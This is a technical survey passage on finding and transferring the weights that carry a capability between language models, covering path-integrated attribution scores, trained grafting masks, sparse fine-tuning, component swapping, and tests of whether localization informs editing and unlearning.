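A computer can only take the gradient at a limited number of points. CNT divides the line into N steps and averages the gradients at the end of each step:

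Aᵢ = −(dᵢ − rᵢ)/N × Σₖ ∂L/∂θᵢ at r + (k/N)(d − r),  for k = 1 to N

With four steps, the example gives these gradients:

| Share of the way to the donor | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Gradient for each weight | −0.469 | −0.750 | −0.656 | 0 |

Their average is −0.469, so each weight scores about 0.47 and the total is 0.94 instead of 1. In this example the error per weight is 1/(2N²), which falls to 0.005 with ten steps. A single step would be useless because it uses the gradient only at the donor, where the loss is also flat.

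Each step requires a forward and a backward pass over all the prompts, so a hundred steps take a hundred times as much compute as the first-order score. *LCA* (Loss Change Allocation; Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2019) uses a better average to find which weights lower the loss at each training step. It averages the gradients with Simpson's rule, which counts the midpoint four times as much as each end. In the example, this gives (0 + 4 × 0.75 + 0)/6 = 0.5, the exact answer, from three gradients.

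Zhao and colleagues do not state how many steps CNT takes. Hanna and colleagues found five sufficient for a related score on a small language model, but their score compares two similar prompts, and two models can be much further apart. One can check whether there are enough steps by comparing the sum of the scores with the measured difference in loss between the recipient and the donor. If the two don't match, the calculation needs more steps.

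*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) uses this calculation, which it calls integrated gradients, to find the parts of an input that matter for a network's output. The calculation corresponds to Aumann and Shapley's older economic rule for sharing a joint cost. Xie, Wang and colleagues applied it to weights instead of inputs in *Finding Discriminative Filters for Specific Degradations in Blind Super-Resolution* (2021). They trained a network to enlarge clean images, then fine-tuned it to remove blur and noise as well. They then replaced a small share of the fine-tuned network's filters (small blocks of weights) with those from the earlier network. This is a deletion by transfer, with the earlier network as the donor. The table gives the resulting change in the output, in thousandths, for three ways of choosing the filters.

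| Filters chosen by | Blurry images, 1% copied | Blurry images, 5% copied | Noisy images, 1% copied | Noisy images, 5% copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path score | 6.68 | 7.53 | 6.62 | 16.28 |
| Size of difference | 0.18 | 2.16 | 0.49 | 3.25 |
| Random choice | 0.07 | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.19 |

Choosing filters by size worked better than choosing them at random, but the 5% chosen by size had less effect than the 1% chosen by the path score. The tests used small image networks without attention layers, and one model was derived from the other, so the path score's advantage may be smaller in a transformer.

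Image researchers still use the method. *Restoring without Forgetting* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula with 50 steps, ranking whole layers first and then the filters within the top layers. In language models, *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) scales a fine-tuning update gradually from zero to full strength and attributes the effect to the rows of its weight matrices. The models had learned to make choices for invented characters, such as which washing machine to buy. In models that could also accurately describe the preferences behind those choices, the row scores for choosing and for describing had a cosine similarity of 0.34, compared with 0.08 in models that described them badly. Somebody planning a transfer could use the same comparison to check whether the target capability shares weights with another ability.

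### Why a straight line

The individual scores depend on the route from recipient to donor, although their total does not. If a moves from 0 to 1 while b stays at 0, the loss doesn't change, so a scores 0. When b then moves, the loss falls from 1 to 0, and b scores 1. Moving b first reverses the result. Detours can produce even stranger scores. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) takes the function ab and adds n trips around the edge of the square before the straight line. The shares become 0.5 + n and 0.5 − n, which still add up to 1 but are poor measures of importance.

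The usual argument for the straight line is symmetry: if swapping a and b doesn't change the loss, and a equals b in each model, they should get equal credit. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) repeats a theorem that, among methods that follow a single path, only the straight line always satisfies this rule. Averaging over several paths can satisfy it too. For example, the credits from the two detours above average to 0.5 for each weight. Symmetry is a reasonable rule for sharing credit, but it doesn't guarantee that the shares predict the effect of copying.

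Lan and colleagues could follow the path that training had taken. A donor and a recipient with separate training histories have no such path, so Zhao and colleagues construct an artificial one. Some of the blended models along it may work badly. This happened in Wang's tests of the small Coder and Math models, but not in the tests of the instruction-tuned ones. If it happens, the scores would still add up correctly, but many of the gradients would come from broken models. Xie and colleagues recommend using two models that lie close together and produce the same content apart from the capability, and Wang's results suggest this advice also holds for language models.

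### What the scores say about a subset

In the example, copying a alone doesn't reduce the loss, even though a and b each have a score of 0.5, half the original loss. With a = 1 and b = 0, the loss is still (1 − 0)² = 1. The score for a comes from blended models in which b also changed, but copying a alone leaves b at 0.

Weights can also be redundant. The following three loss functions all equal 1 in the recipient and 0 in the donor, and under each of them a and b both score exactly 0.5.

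| Loss | Score of a | Score of b | Loss after copying only a |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1 − ab)² | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| ½(1 − a)² + ½(1 − b)² | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1 − a)²(1 − b)² | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the top row the weights need each other, in the middle row they work separately, and in the bottom row either one is enough. Someone who saw only the scores could not tell which case applied. *A Step Towards Forgetting* (2026) makes a similar point about the parts of a single training update, which can interact in ways that reinforce or oppose their separate effects.

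Additive scores divide the difference between two complete models among the weights, and show whether each weight's change helped or hurt on the way from one model to the other. The sum of the scores for a chosen subset accurately predicts the effect of transferring it only if the subset and the remaining weights interact little. The ranking can still be useful when that prediction is wrong. In the example, a and b have equal scores, so a cut-off normally takes both or neither, but in a real model, two weights that depend on each other may have different scores, and a cut-off may take one without the other.

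Tang and colleagues argue that the effect of post-training lies in the overall distribution of the weight changes, and that inferring it from one or a few weights is probably futile. The two-weight example supports them for single weights. But they rescaled changes throughout the model and did not test a small subset chosen by score. Xie and colleagues nearly removed deblurring by replacing 1% of the filters, which is evidence against extending the argument to subsets.

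Selecting weights in a better order may recover some of what the scores miss. Hanna and colleagues found that a greedy search over scored connections gave a more faithful account of a model's behaviour than taking the highest scores. They ranked connections by absolute value, because a connection that hinders a behaviour is still part of the explanation. A transfer has a different purpose, so CNT keeps the sign and copies the weights with the highest scores. Copying a weight with a large negative score should make the result worse. Running the edited model is the only reliable way to test the selection.

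### The loss that CNT uses

A path score can only be as specific as its loss. If the loss measured only the target capability, the weights with the highest scores could include many that every capability needs. Zhao and colleagues therefore add a second term, which compares the model with the original recipient on prompts that don't involve the target. Writing H for the cross-entropy between a reference model, named first, and the model θ under test, the two versions are:

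- addition: L(θ) = H(donor, θ) on target prompts + H(recipient, θ) on other prompts
- deletion: L(θ) = −H(recipient, θ) on target prompts + H(recipient, θ) on other prompts

The model should answer target prompts as the donor does when a capability is added, and stop answering them as the recipient did when one is deleted. Deletion therefore flips the sign of the target term and uses the recipient as the reference. The preservation term stays the same. Neither version needs correct answers to the prompts, because the reference model's next-word probabilities serve as the standard.

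Since the scores add up to L(r) − L(d), it is possible to work out what they share between them. In a deletion, the terms for the models' own uncertainty cancel, which leaves

Σ Aᵢ = KL(recipient ‖ donor) on target prompts − KL(recipient ‖ donor) on other prompts

The total is large only if the two models' answers differ more on target prompts than on other prompts. The same subtraction applies to each weight, so a weight scores about zero if it moves the answers to both kinds of prompt equally far from the recipient's. When adding a capability, the target term becomes KL(donor ‖ recipient) and the other term stays the same.

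The deletion loss also has the zero-gradient problem from the two-weight example, but here it affects every weight at once. The cross-entropy usually takes the recipient's probabilities as its target. The gradient for a word's raw score, before the model turns scores into probabilities, is then the tested model's probability minus the recipient's. In the earlier two-word example, the tested model's probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4 and the recipient's were 0.8 and 0.2, so these gradients are −0.2 and +0.2. At the start of the line, the tested model is the recipient itself, so the differences are 0.8 − 0.8 and 0.2 − 0.2. Both are zero, which makes the gradient for every weight zero too, even after the loss's sign is flipped. A first-order score at the recipient would therefore rate all 8 billion weights equally. Hanna and colleagues had the same problem with KL divergence when they compared an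 unaltered model with itself, and solved it by blending inputs. CNT blends weights instead, and the gradient is generally nonzero from the first step onwards.

For additions, the target term compares the recipient with the donor, so its gradient is nonzero from the start. But the preservation term still compares the recipient with itself, so its gradient starts at zero and a first-order score at that point would ignore it. Even for additions, the preservation term can therefore influence the choice of weights only if they are scored along the path.

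The deletion loss rewards any change from the recipient's old answers on target prompts, even to gibberish. Copying values only from a working donor limits the damage, as does the preservation term, which penalises weights that change the recipient's answers to other prompts.

### Contrast pairs

The preservation term needs prompts that don't require the target capability, and the choice of these prompts strongly affects which weights score highly. Suppose the aim is to make a model able to write in rhyme, and one target prompt is "Describe the sea in four rhyming lines." If the other prompts are all sums, the preservation term protects arithmetic, so weights that the model uses to write about the sea or to keep to four lines can score highly even though they have nothing to do with rhyme.

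A contrast pair avoids this by changing as little as possible:

- with the target capability: "Describe the sea in four rhyming lines."
- without it: "Describe the sea in four plain lines."

Both prompts call for English, a description of the sea and a count to four. The preservation term lowers the score of a weight that affects any of these, because that weight affects both answers. A weight that matters only for rhyme affects only the first answer, so it keeps its score. Paired prompts never match perfectly, though. These two also differ in the words "rhyming" and "plain", so a weight that only helps the model recognise the word "rhyming" may also score well.

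Zhao and colleagues collect prompts that use the capability and have a commercial chatbot write the partners. They instruct it to remove only the elements that call for the target capability and otherwise stay as close as possible to the original, keeping its grammar, structure, topic and context. This takes little work, but it leaves the definition of the capability to the chatbot. If it turned the rhyming prompt into "Describe the sea," the pair would also differ in length and format, and the scores would reflect those differences as well as rhyme.

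Hanna and colleagues use similar pairs to study grammar, such as "The keys on the cabinet", which calls for "are", and "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is". They replace signals from one sentence with signals from the other inside a single model. CNT instead runs the two prompts separately and uses them in different terms of the loss. Xie and colleagues have no paired prompts, but they subtract each filter's score on other kinds of damaged image from its score on the target kind. Without the subtraction, replacing the deblurring filters also took away the network's ability to remove noise.

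The effect of the second prompt varies between models. When Zhao and colleagues dropped it and scored the weights with target prompts alone, 89% of the selected weights stayed the same in Llama-3-8B but only 27% in Mistral-Nemo. CNT selects well under 1% of a model's weights, so two random selections would share less than 1%, and even a 27% overlap is far above chance. General knowledge, as measured by MMLU after the edits, hardly differed between the two versions, even in Mistral-Nemo, where nearly three quarters of the selection changed. Llama-3-8B scored 68.14 with pairs and 68.17 without, while Mistral-Nemo scored 69.31 with pairs and 68.93 without. Two models are too few to show why one is more sensitive to the pairing than the other.

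The number of pairs seems to matter little. Zhao and colleagues copied weights into a model that often failed to refuse harmful requests, a procedure they call alignment enhancement. They then tested the edited model on 300 requests it should refuse and 300 it should answer. It handled 93.50% of the requests correctly with 32 pairs, 95.16% with 64, and 94.66% with 128. The gap between 32 and 128 pairs is about seven requests out of 600, which could easily be chance.

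The choice of prompts had an effect of similar size. With 64 pairs from a mix of sources, the model handled 95.00% of the requests correctly. This fell to 94.00% when the prompts left out one topic, and to 93.16% when none was phrased as a question. These differences are again small, but varying the wording takes no extra work, and if all the prompts share one sentence form, the preservation term has no examples of any other.

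## Finding the subset by training a mask or by swapping components

Attribution scores predict which weights to copy before any transfer is made. Researchers have also looked for the right subset more directly. Some train the transfer mask, adjusting it until the edited model does well on the task. Others copy one component at a time and measure what the recipient gains.

### Training the mask

When Panigrahi and colleagues introduced model grafting in 2023, the obvious candidates were the weights that fine-tuning had changed most. Copying only those worked badly when the mask was small, so they used them as a starting point and corrected the choice by training. The procedure has four steps:

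1. Put ones in the mask at the 0.001% of weights that changed most, and zeros elsewhere.
2. Give every weight an adjustable number S and pass it through a sigmoid, σ, the curve that kept the textbook neuron's output between 0 and 1. Here σ(S) is the degree to which the weight's mask entry flips from its starting value.
3. Build the edited model with this soft mask, measure its loss on labelled examples of the task, and adjust the S values by gradient descent for 100 steps. The weights of both models stay fixed.
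4. Round each mask entry to 0 or 1.

The soft mask in the third step is

mask = start × (1 − σ(S)) + (1 − start) × σ(S)

With invented values of σ(S), four weights might end up like this:

| Starting entry | σ(S) after training | Soft mask | Rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Training removed the second weight and added the third. Every σ(S) begins near 0, so the first soft mask is almost identical to the starting mask. The loss doesn't penalize extra 1s in the mask, so the mask stays small mainly because training is short.

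By the chain rule, the slope of the loss with respect to one mask entry is

∂L/∂m = (d − r) × ∂L/∂θ

This is the first-order score with its sign reversed, but training recomputes it after every step, on a model that already contains part of the donor. The mask can therefore include two weights that help only in combination, provided both of their mask entries start slightly above zero. The method needs labelled examples and one trainable number per weight, so each step takes roughly as much compute as a step of fine-tuning.

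Panigrahi and colleagues tested this on RoBERTa-base, a language model from 2019 with about 100 million weights, fine-tuned separately on 13 classification tasks. Some tasks involve a single sentence, such as judging whether a film review is positive. Others involve two, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Each mask selected fewer than 8,500 weights, or 0.01%. These are the averages for the larger of two training-set sizes, in percent (two of the two-sentence tasks use F1, a related score, instead of accuracy):

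| Tasks | Accuracy, fine-tuned | Accuracy, grafted | Calibration error, fine-tuned | Calibration error, grafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence | 92.0 | 91.3 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Two-sentence | 84.3 | 80.9 | 13.2 | 3.6 |

Calibration error is the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The fine-tuned models were often very confident in wrong answers, and the grafted ones much less so.

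The headline figure of more than 95% of the fine-tuned performance slightly overstates how much the graft kept, because it includes the accuracy that guessing would achieve. On QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, guessing scores about 50%. Accuracy fell from 88.0% to 84.7%, so the graft kept 96% of the accuracy but only 91% of the improvement over guessing.

The copied values seem to matter as well as the positions. Panigrahi and colleagues also reset the chosen weights to their original values and trained only those weights. The retrained model scored 87.4% on QNLI, beating the graft. But on SNLI, a sentence-pair task that neither model had trained on, the graft scored 80.1% and the retrained model 66.4%.

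### Masks for different tasks

In another experiment, Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned one RoBERTa model on eight tasks at once and trained a separate mask for each task. The masks hardly overlapped, although similar tasks, such as two kinds of sentiment analysis, shared somewhat more weights. Copying the weights for one task improved performance on that task and a few related ones. For example, copying the weights for MRPC, a test of recognising paraphrases, also improved performance on QQP, which tests the same thing on questions, but copying the weights for QQP didn't improve performance on MRPC. Copying the combined weights for a group of tasks recovered around 70% of the group's gains.

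This is good evidence that the masks are specific to their tasks, but the training did not require it, since a mask that damaged every other task would have had the same loss. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) builds on this approach and trains for specificity directly. Each of its masks covers one fact, such as the capital of France, in one kind of task. The training selects components that are necessary (without them the model drops to chance), sufficient (they carry the fact even when the prompt is corrupted) and specific to that fact and task. The masks select whole neurons and attention heads, so training them also takes far less compute. Such a mask for Llama 3 8B would have about 460,000 entries instead of 8 billion.

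### The donor's optimiser

The 0.01% result depends on how the donor was trained. Panigrahi and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. When they fine-tuned on a single task with AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, they found no small mask that worked well. AdamW divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so weights with small gradients move almost as far as weights with large ones. This probably spreads the skill over many small changes.

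Adding an L1 penalty on the total distance that the weights move during fine-tuning made small masks work again. The AdamW model trained on several tasks at once didn't need the penalty. The paper suggests that having to do well on many tasks may push a model to keep its skills separate.

RoBERTa-base is tiny by current standards, so the finding is mainly of historical interest. But the optimiser still matters in larger models, at least in reinforcement learning, where a model trains on rewards for its own answers. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning changed only 5% to 30% of the weights in ten language models. The changed weights were spread over nearly all the matrices. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found that AdamW changed about 9% of the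 weights in Qwen3-8B and SGD about 0.01%, yet the two resulting models had similar average scores on six reasoning tests, 69.5 and 70.0.

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute part of the difference to AdamW's separate step size for each weight. RMSProp, another optimiser with this feature, changed 14% of the weights, while SGD with momentum, which lacks it, changed 0.01%. Rounding also plays a part, because the models store weights at low precision and a weight counts as unchanged if its update is too small to register.

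Some donors therefore need no mask. If SGD changed only 0.01% of an 8-billion-weight model, copying the roughly 800,000 changed weights into the original model reproduces the donor. A donor trained with AdamW would have around 700 million changed weights, so selecting among them is still worthwhile. Neither comparison tested whether a smaller subset would be enough. Their results also don't carry over directly to ordinary fine-tuning on examples, where SGD usually trains large transformers poorly.

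### Combining masks from several donors

He, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Localize-and-Stitch*, use trained masks to merge several fine-tuned models into one. They drop the starting mask, so σ(S) is itself the soft mask, and they penalise its size. With τ for the task vector, they minimise

task loss of (r + σ(S) × τ) + λ × Σ σ(S)

Each mask entry now carries a penalty, λ, so a weight stays in the mask only if its contribution to the task outweighs that penalty. After rounding, a mask of about 1% of the weights recovered 99% of the fine-tuned performance. Eight labelled examples per class were enough to train a better mask than one made by selecting the weights that changed most.

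He and colleagues combine the masks by adding each donor's masked changes to the common base model and averaging the changes where masks overlap. If two donors' masks include the same weight, and their changes are +0.4 and −0.2, the weight moves by +0.1. If only the first donor's mask includes it, it moves by the full +0.4. Small masks help because they rarely overlap. Most pairs shared less than 5% of the positions that either mask included.

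Twelve separately fine-tuned RoBERTa models averaged 81.1% on their own tasks. The merged model averaged 75.9%, compared with 73.9% for the best rival method and 56.3% for whole-model averaging. A version that used no labelled data and took the 5% of weights that had changed most reached 73.4%. Size of change is therefore a usable guide to which weights to select, if the mask can be five times larger than the trained one.

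The test on a bigger model is less informative. He and colleagues merged three versions of GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. The merged model averaged 36.7% across three tests, compared with 34.4% for plain averaging and 41.1% for the separate models. On one of the tests, MMLU, even the specialised model scored only 27.3%, barely above guessing, so there was hardly any skill to preserve.

In RoBERTa, most of the selected weights were in the layer normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers passing between components. These weights are a tiny part of the model, but each one multiplies or shifts one number for every word in the text, so it makes sense that a few could have a large effect. Methods that search only attention heads and neurons cannot find these weights.

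### Making the donor sparse in advance

Whoever trains the donor can choose beforehand which weights will change. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi, 2025) presents TaLoS, which freezes 90% to 99% of the weights and fine-tunes the rest. The task vector is then zero at every frozen position, so there is no need to search for the subset afterwards.

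TaLoS trains only the weights that matter least to the original model. It measures each weight's sensitivity as the average squared gradient of the log-probability that the model gives to its answers, and selects the weights with the lowest values. This limits interference with other tasks. As in the first-order score, a weight's effect is roughly its change times its gradient, so if the gradients are close to zero for inputs from other tasks, the outputs for those inputs barely change. The gradients are also small on the target task, but training can make many small effects add up there.

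This only works if the insensitive weights are the same for every task, since whoever trains a donor seldom has data for all the other tasks. Iurada and colleagues tested this by finding the least sensitive weights with data from one task, setting them to zero, and measuring the model's accuracy on other tasks. In the two larger models, accuracy stayed within about 6% of its original value on every task. Accuracy varied more in the smaller models.

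They then added several task vectors to one model. In separate tests, they subtracted single task vectors to remove a skill, and the edited model had to keep at least 95% of its accuracy on a control task. ViT-B/32 is an image model and T5-Large is a text model. All figures are average accuracies in percent.

| Training method | Addition, ViT-B/32 (higher is better) | Addition, T5-Large (higher is better) | Subtraction, ViT-B/32 (lower is better) | Subtraction, T5-Large (lower is better) |
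|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 47.7 | 51.7 | 47.7 | 51.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.3 | 75.4 | 24.0 | 41.5 |
| LoTA | 64.9 | 75.8 | 21.1 | 44.3 |
| TaLoS | 79.7 | 79.1 | 11.0 | 37.2 |

LoTA, like TaLoS, is a sparse method, but it trains the weights that matter most for the task. In the image model, its task vectors interfered with each other much more than those from TaLoS, so sparsity alone doesn't explain the gain from TaLoS. With every method, removing a language skill was much harder than removing an image skill.

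TaLoS doesn't help with models that other people have already trained and released. It also doesn't show which weights hold an ordinary donor's skill. The weights it chooses are safe to change because they have low sensitivity, but low sensitivity doesn't show what they did before.

### Swapping one component at a time

In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) search for the capability in models that are already trained. They copy one attention head or neuron at a time from an instruction-tuned Llama model into its base version, and measure how much of the ability to follow an instruction the base model gains. They study six instructions that a program can check, such as writing everything in capitals or using no commas.

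A single neuron rarely changes the text that a model writes, so they needed a finer measure than right or wrong answers. They ran the instruction-tuned model on prompts with and without the instruction and averaged the difference in its activations. This gives a direction that stands for "write in capitals". They took it from the layer where adding it to the base model did most to restore the behaviour, which was always in the middle or later part of the network. After each swap, they measured how closely the base model's activations at that layer pointed in this direction:

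share restored = (similarity after swap − similarity in base) / (similarity in tuned model − similarity in base)

If the similarity is 0.20 in the base model, 0.60 in the tuned model and 0.24 after a swap, the component restored 10% of the signal.

Sun and colleagues copy all of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, but only the query and output weights of an attention head, because several heads may share the keys and values. A head whose training mainly changed its keys or values could therefore score too low.

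Testing every neuron with an exact swap takes days, so they first screen the candidates with an estimate, which sums the first-order scores of all the weights in a component. The table compares the top-ranked components under the estimate and under exact swaps, averaged over the six instructions. The times are for three RTX 4090 graphics cards.

| Model | Shared among top 20 heads | Time for heads, exact and estimated | Shared among top 1,000 neurons | Time for neurons, exact and estimated |
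|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66% | 6 minutes, 4 seconds | 80% | 25 hours, 6 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68% | 18 minutes, 5 seconds | 53% | 5.6 days, 5 seconds |
| Llama-2-13B | 66% | 52 minutes, 16 seconds | 49% | 20 days, 28 seconds |

The 8B model has 458,752 neurons, so two random lists of 1,000 would share about two. The estimate takes five seconds and reaches an overlap of 53%, which is far better. But researchers who run exact swaps only on the neurons it picks never test the ones it missed, which in the 13B model are half of the best thousand. For heads, the estimate saves so little time that there is little reason not to swap them all.

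The highest-ranked components were mostly neurons in early layers. Activation patching, a common technique that copies a component's output during a run instead of its weights, pointed instead to attention heads in the middle layers. Sun and colleagues interpret this difference to mean that early neurons produce the signal, the middle heads collect it and pass it on, and later neurons turn it into text. On this reading, a head can have the right output in the tuned model without holding the skill in its own weights, because it only relays what earlier neurons supply.

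Their follow-up tests support this. Removing a few of the middle heads badly damaged the behaviour, but copying those heads into the base model restored little of it. Removing the early neurons also damaged the behaviour, and copying them helped restore it. Sun and colleagues then compared the two methods by copying the top 5% of components chosen by each into the base model. Weight Patching's choices restored a substantial part of the behaviour, and consistently more than activation patching's. A component's importance while the model runs is therefore a poor guide to which weights to copy.

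Sun and colleagues also used the scores to merge models. They took three versions of Llama-2-13B, fine-tuned for instructions, mathematics and code, and at each component gave more weight to the version that scored higher there. Their method had the best average over six tests in three of four combinations. One of the six tests was IFEval, from which they had drawn the six instructions, and leaving it out of the average changes the ranking. In the table, the rival is the other method with the best six-test average.

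| Models merged | Weight Patching, six tests | Best rival, six tests | Weight Patching, without IFEval | Same rival, without IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and instructions | 37.75 | 34.53 | 34.51 | 34.78 |
| Code and mathematics | 33.16 | 33.74 | 34.92 | 35.68 |
| Instructions and mathematics | 37.65 | 36.74 | 37.61 | 37.92 |
| All three | 37.79 | 36.99 | 36.91 | 38.10 |

The whole advantage comes from IFEval. This is good evidence that the scores identify weights for following instructions, but the merged models did slightly worse than the best alternative on everything else combined.

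### Components that work only together

A single swap changes one component and leaves the rest of the recipient as it was. If that component works only in combination with another, it appears useless, just as either weight did alone in the two-weight example. Sun and colleagues found signs of this among the early neurons. Removing a fairly small group of them made the behaviour collapse abruptly, although no single neuron accounted for it. The middle heads may be another case, since the base model lacks the signal they would pass on.

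Testing all combinations is infeasible. The neurons of Llama-3.1-8B form about 105 billion pairs. The exact swaps above took about one second each, so testing the pairs alone would take about 3,500 years.

A common compromise is to test components one at a time and then test combinations of the best ones. In *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) did this to find attention heads whose removal improves a model. They removed each head in turn, kept the ten most promising, and tested all 165 pairs and triples among them. In SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, removing the best combination raised accuracy on held-out arithmetic problems from 70.4% to 83.5%. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the search can miss the best set, because a head whose removal helps only in combination with others may not make the top ten.

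Testing only one capability can also make a component seem specific to that capability when it isn't. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing one head in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B cut the score on a coding test from 68.3% to zero. The same removal also lowered the score on a test of everyday reasoning by 32.4 points and on a test of school mathematics by 9.1 points.

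Copying larger blocks is another way to keep components that work together in the same transfer. Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, copied runs of neighbouring layers from reasoning-trained models into related instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion weights. To choose the layers, they gave the reasoning-trained model and its base model the same 87 mathematics problems. In each model, they measured how similar each layer's activations were to those elsewhere in the network, and they picked the run of layers where this pattern differed most between the two models.

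Without further training, the copied layers raised average accuracy by 3.2 points on those 87 problems, and by 4.2 and 5.1 points on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The edited models still solved 91.9% of the problems they had solved before, compared with 82.2% when the copied block came from elsewhere in the network. The layers whose weights had changed most were not the ones where the pattern had shifted, and choosing a block of the same width by size of weight change gave lower accuracy in all 18 comparisons.

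Transferring whole blocks is imprecise, however. The blocks contained 15% to 35% of all layers, over a thousand times the share of weights that CNT copied in the addition described earlier, and they transferred other behaviors along with the reasoning, such as longer answers. The transfer also did not always help. In the Llama model with 8 billion weights, accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell by 1.9 points.

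*Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) describes a method that allows finer swaps than any fixed mask by choosing between the base and fine-tuned versions of each component separately at every word position. For example, it can use the fine-tuned feed-forward networks only at the last word of a prompt. This can show at which positions a component is needed, as well as where it is in the model. Because the method switches weights while the model runs, it can guide a transfer but doesn't itself produce a single edited model.

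## Testing whether the selected weights hold the capability

When copying a few weights gives a model a capability or takes one away, it is tempting to conclude that those weights hold it. A working transfer could support any of three claims:

- sufficiency: copying these weights is enough to change the behaviour
- storage: these weights store the capability
- best edit: changing these weights is the best way to change the behaviour

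A successful transfer is direct evidence only for the first.

### A model with three weights

Take a model that converts inches to centimetres and kilograms to pounds. The weights k and q hold the conversion factors, and a third weight, s, multiplies both answers:

centimetres = s × k × inches,  pounds = s × q × kilograms

In the recipient, k = 2.54, q = 2.2 and s = 1. In the donor, all three weights are 0. The aim is to remove the inch conversion and keep the other one.

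| Weight copied | Answer for 10 inches | Answer for 10 kilograms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4 | 22 |
| s | 0 | 0 |
| k | 0 | 22 |

Copying s is enough to remove the conversion, so the first claim holds for s. The second claim doesn't hold, because the factor 2.54 is still in k, and setting s back to 1 restores the old answers exactly. The third claim doesn't hold either, because copying k removes the same conversion without harming the ability to convert kilograms.

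The same confusion can arise when adding a capability. If a recipient had the right factors but s = 0, copying s = 1 from a working donor would seem to transfer both conversions, even though the recipient already stored them.

### Editing a fact where it isn't stored

Researchers often test a claim about where a model stores a capability by editing that place and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, argue that this test is incomplete because a successful edit doesn't show that edits work better where the evidence for storage is stronger, that the edit had to be made there, or that no other place would have been better.

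They tested this on simple facts, which they located by causal tracing. In one example, a model reads "The Space Needle is in the city of" and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the words "Space Needle" cuts this to 0.001. The researchers then restore the original signals in a few neighbouring layers and measure how much of the probability returns:

tracing effect = (restored − noised) / (clean − noised)

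If restoring some layers brought the probability back to 0.462, their tracing effect would be 0.5, which suggests that they carry much of the fact.

Hase and colleagues then used ROME, a method that rewrites one feed-forward matrix, to make the 6-billion-weight model GPT-J give false answers for 652 facts, testing edits in nine different layers. If facts are easiest to change where they are stored, the edits should work best in layers with a large tracing effect. In layer 6, ROME's usual target, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13, and in most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

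One reason is that ROME achieved over 96% of the possible change in every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But tracing was hardly more useful with three other editing methods, or when the aim was to erase or reinforce a fact. It never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that accumulates in others. Causal tracing also measures the information in a model's activations, which may differ from what its weights store, as Sun and colleagues found for the middle attention heads. A stronger test would use facts whose location in the weights is known.

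### Unlearning with a known location

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, after first checking three existing methods for choosing which weights to change. They tried to make two models forget a tenth of a set of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. Each method picked the 10% of feed-forward neurons that seemed most relevant, and the unlearning changed only those neurons' outgoing weights. To compare the methods fairly, they measured forgetting when each model's general usefulness had dropped to 95% of its starting value.

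Random neurons did better than those selected by any of the three methods. In Llama 3.1 8B, the forgetting score, where higher is better, was −20.37 before unlearning. It rose to −14.87 with random neurons and to between −16.84 and −15.97 with selected ones. The order was the same in the second model, OLMo 2 7B. Two of the three methods normally select individual weights or larger modules, and adapting them to neurons may have made them worse.

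The main experiment removes that doubt by fixing the location in advance:

1. Train the model on the answers that it should keep, changing any weights.
2. Pick a random 10% of the neurons and train the answers to be forgotten into their outgoing weights only.
3. Unlearn those answers twice from the same starting point, once by changing only the true location and once by changing only a different random 10%.

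Lee and colleagues repeated this with four unlearning methods, two models and two measures. None of the 16 comparisons showed a clear difference between the true and the random location, with every p-value above 0.3. With only five runs per setting, they could have missed a small advantage. For example, with one method in Llama, the true location scored −8.56 and the random one −9.45, but the scores typically varied by 1.4 to 1.9 between runs.

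Editing the wrong weight can work as well as editing the right one. Suppose a unit's output is (a + b) × x, and training has stored something by raising a by 0.5. Lowering either a or b by 0.5 restores the old output for every x, but lowering b leaves the stored change in a. The measures that Lee and colleagues used depend on a model's outputs, so they cannot show whether an edit erased an answer or cancelled it out.

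### Why a random subset can be enough

Random subsets can also be enough to transfer a capability. *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DARE, short for Drop And REscale. It sets each entry of a task vector to zero with probability p, divides the remaining entries by 1 − p, and adds the result to the base model. Dropping 90% of the entries barely changed the performance of most fine-tuned models, and a mathematics model with 70 billion weights still did well with 99% dropped.

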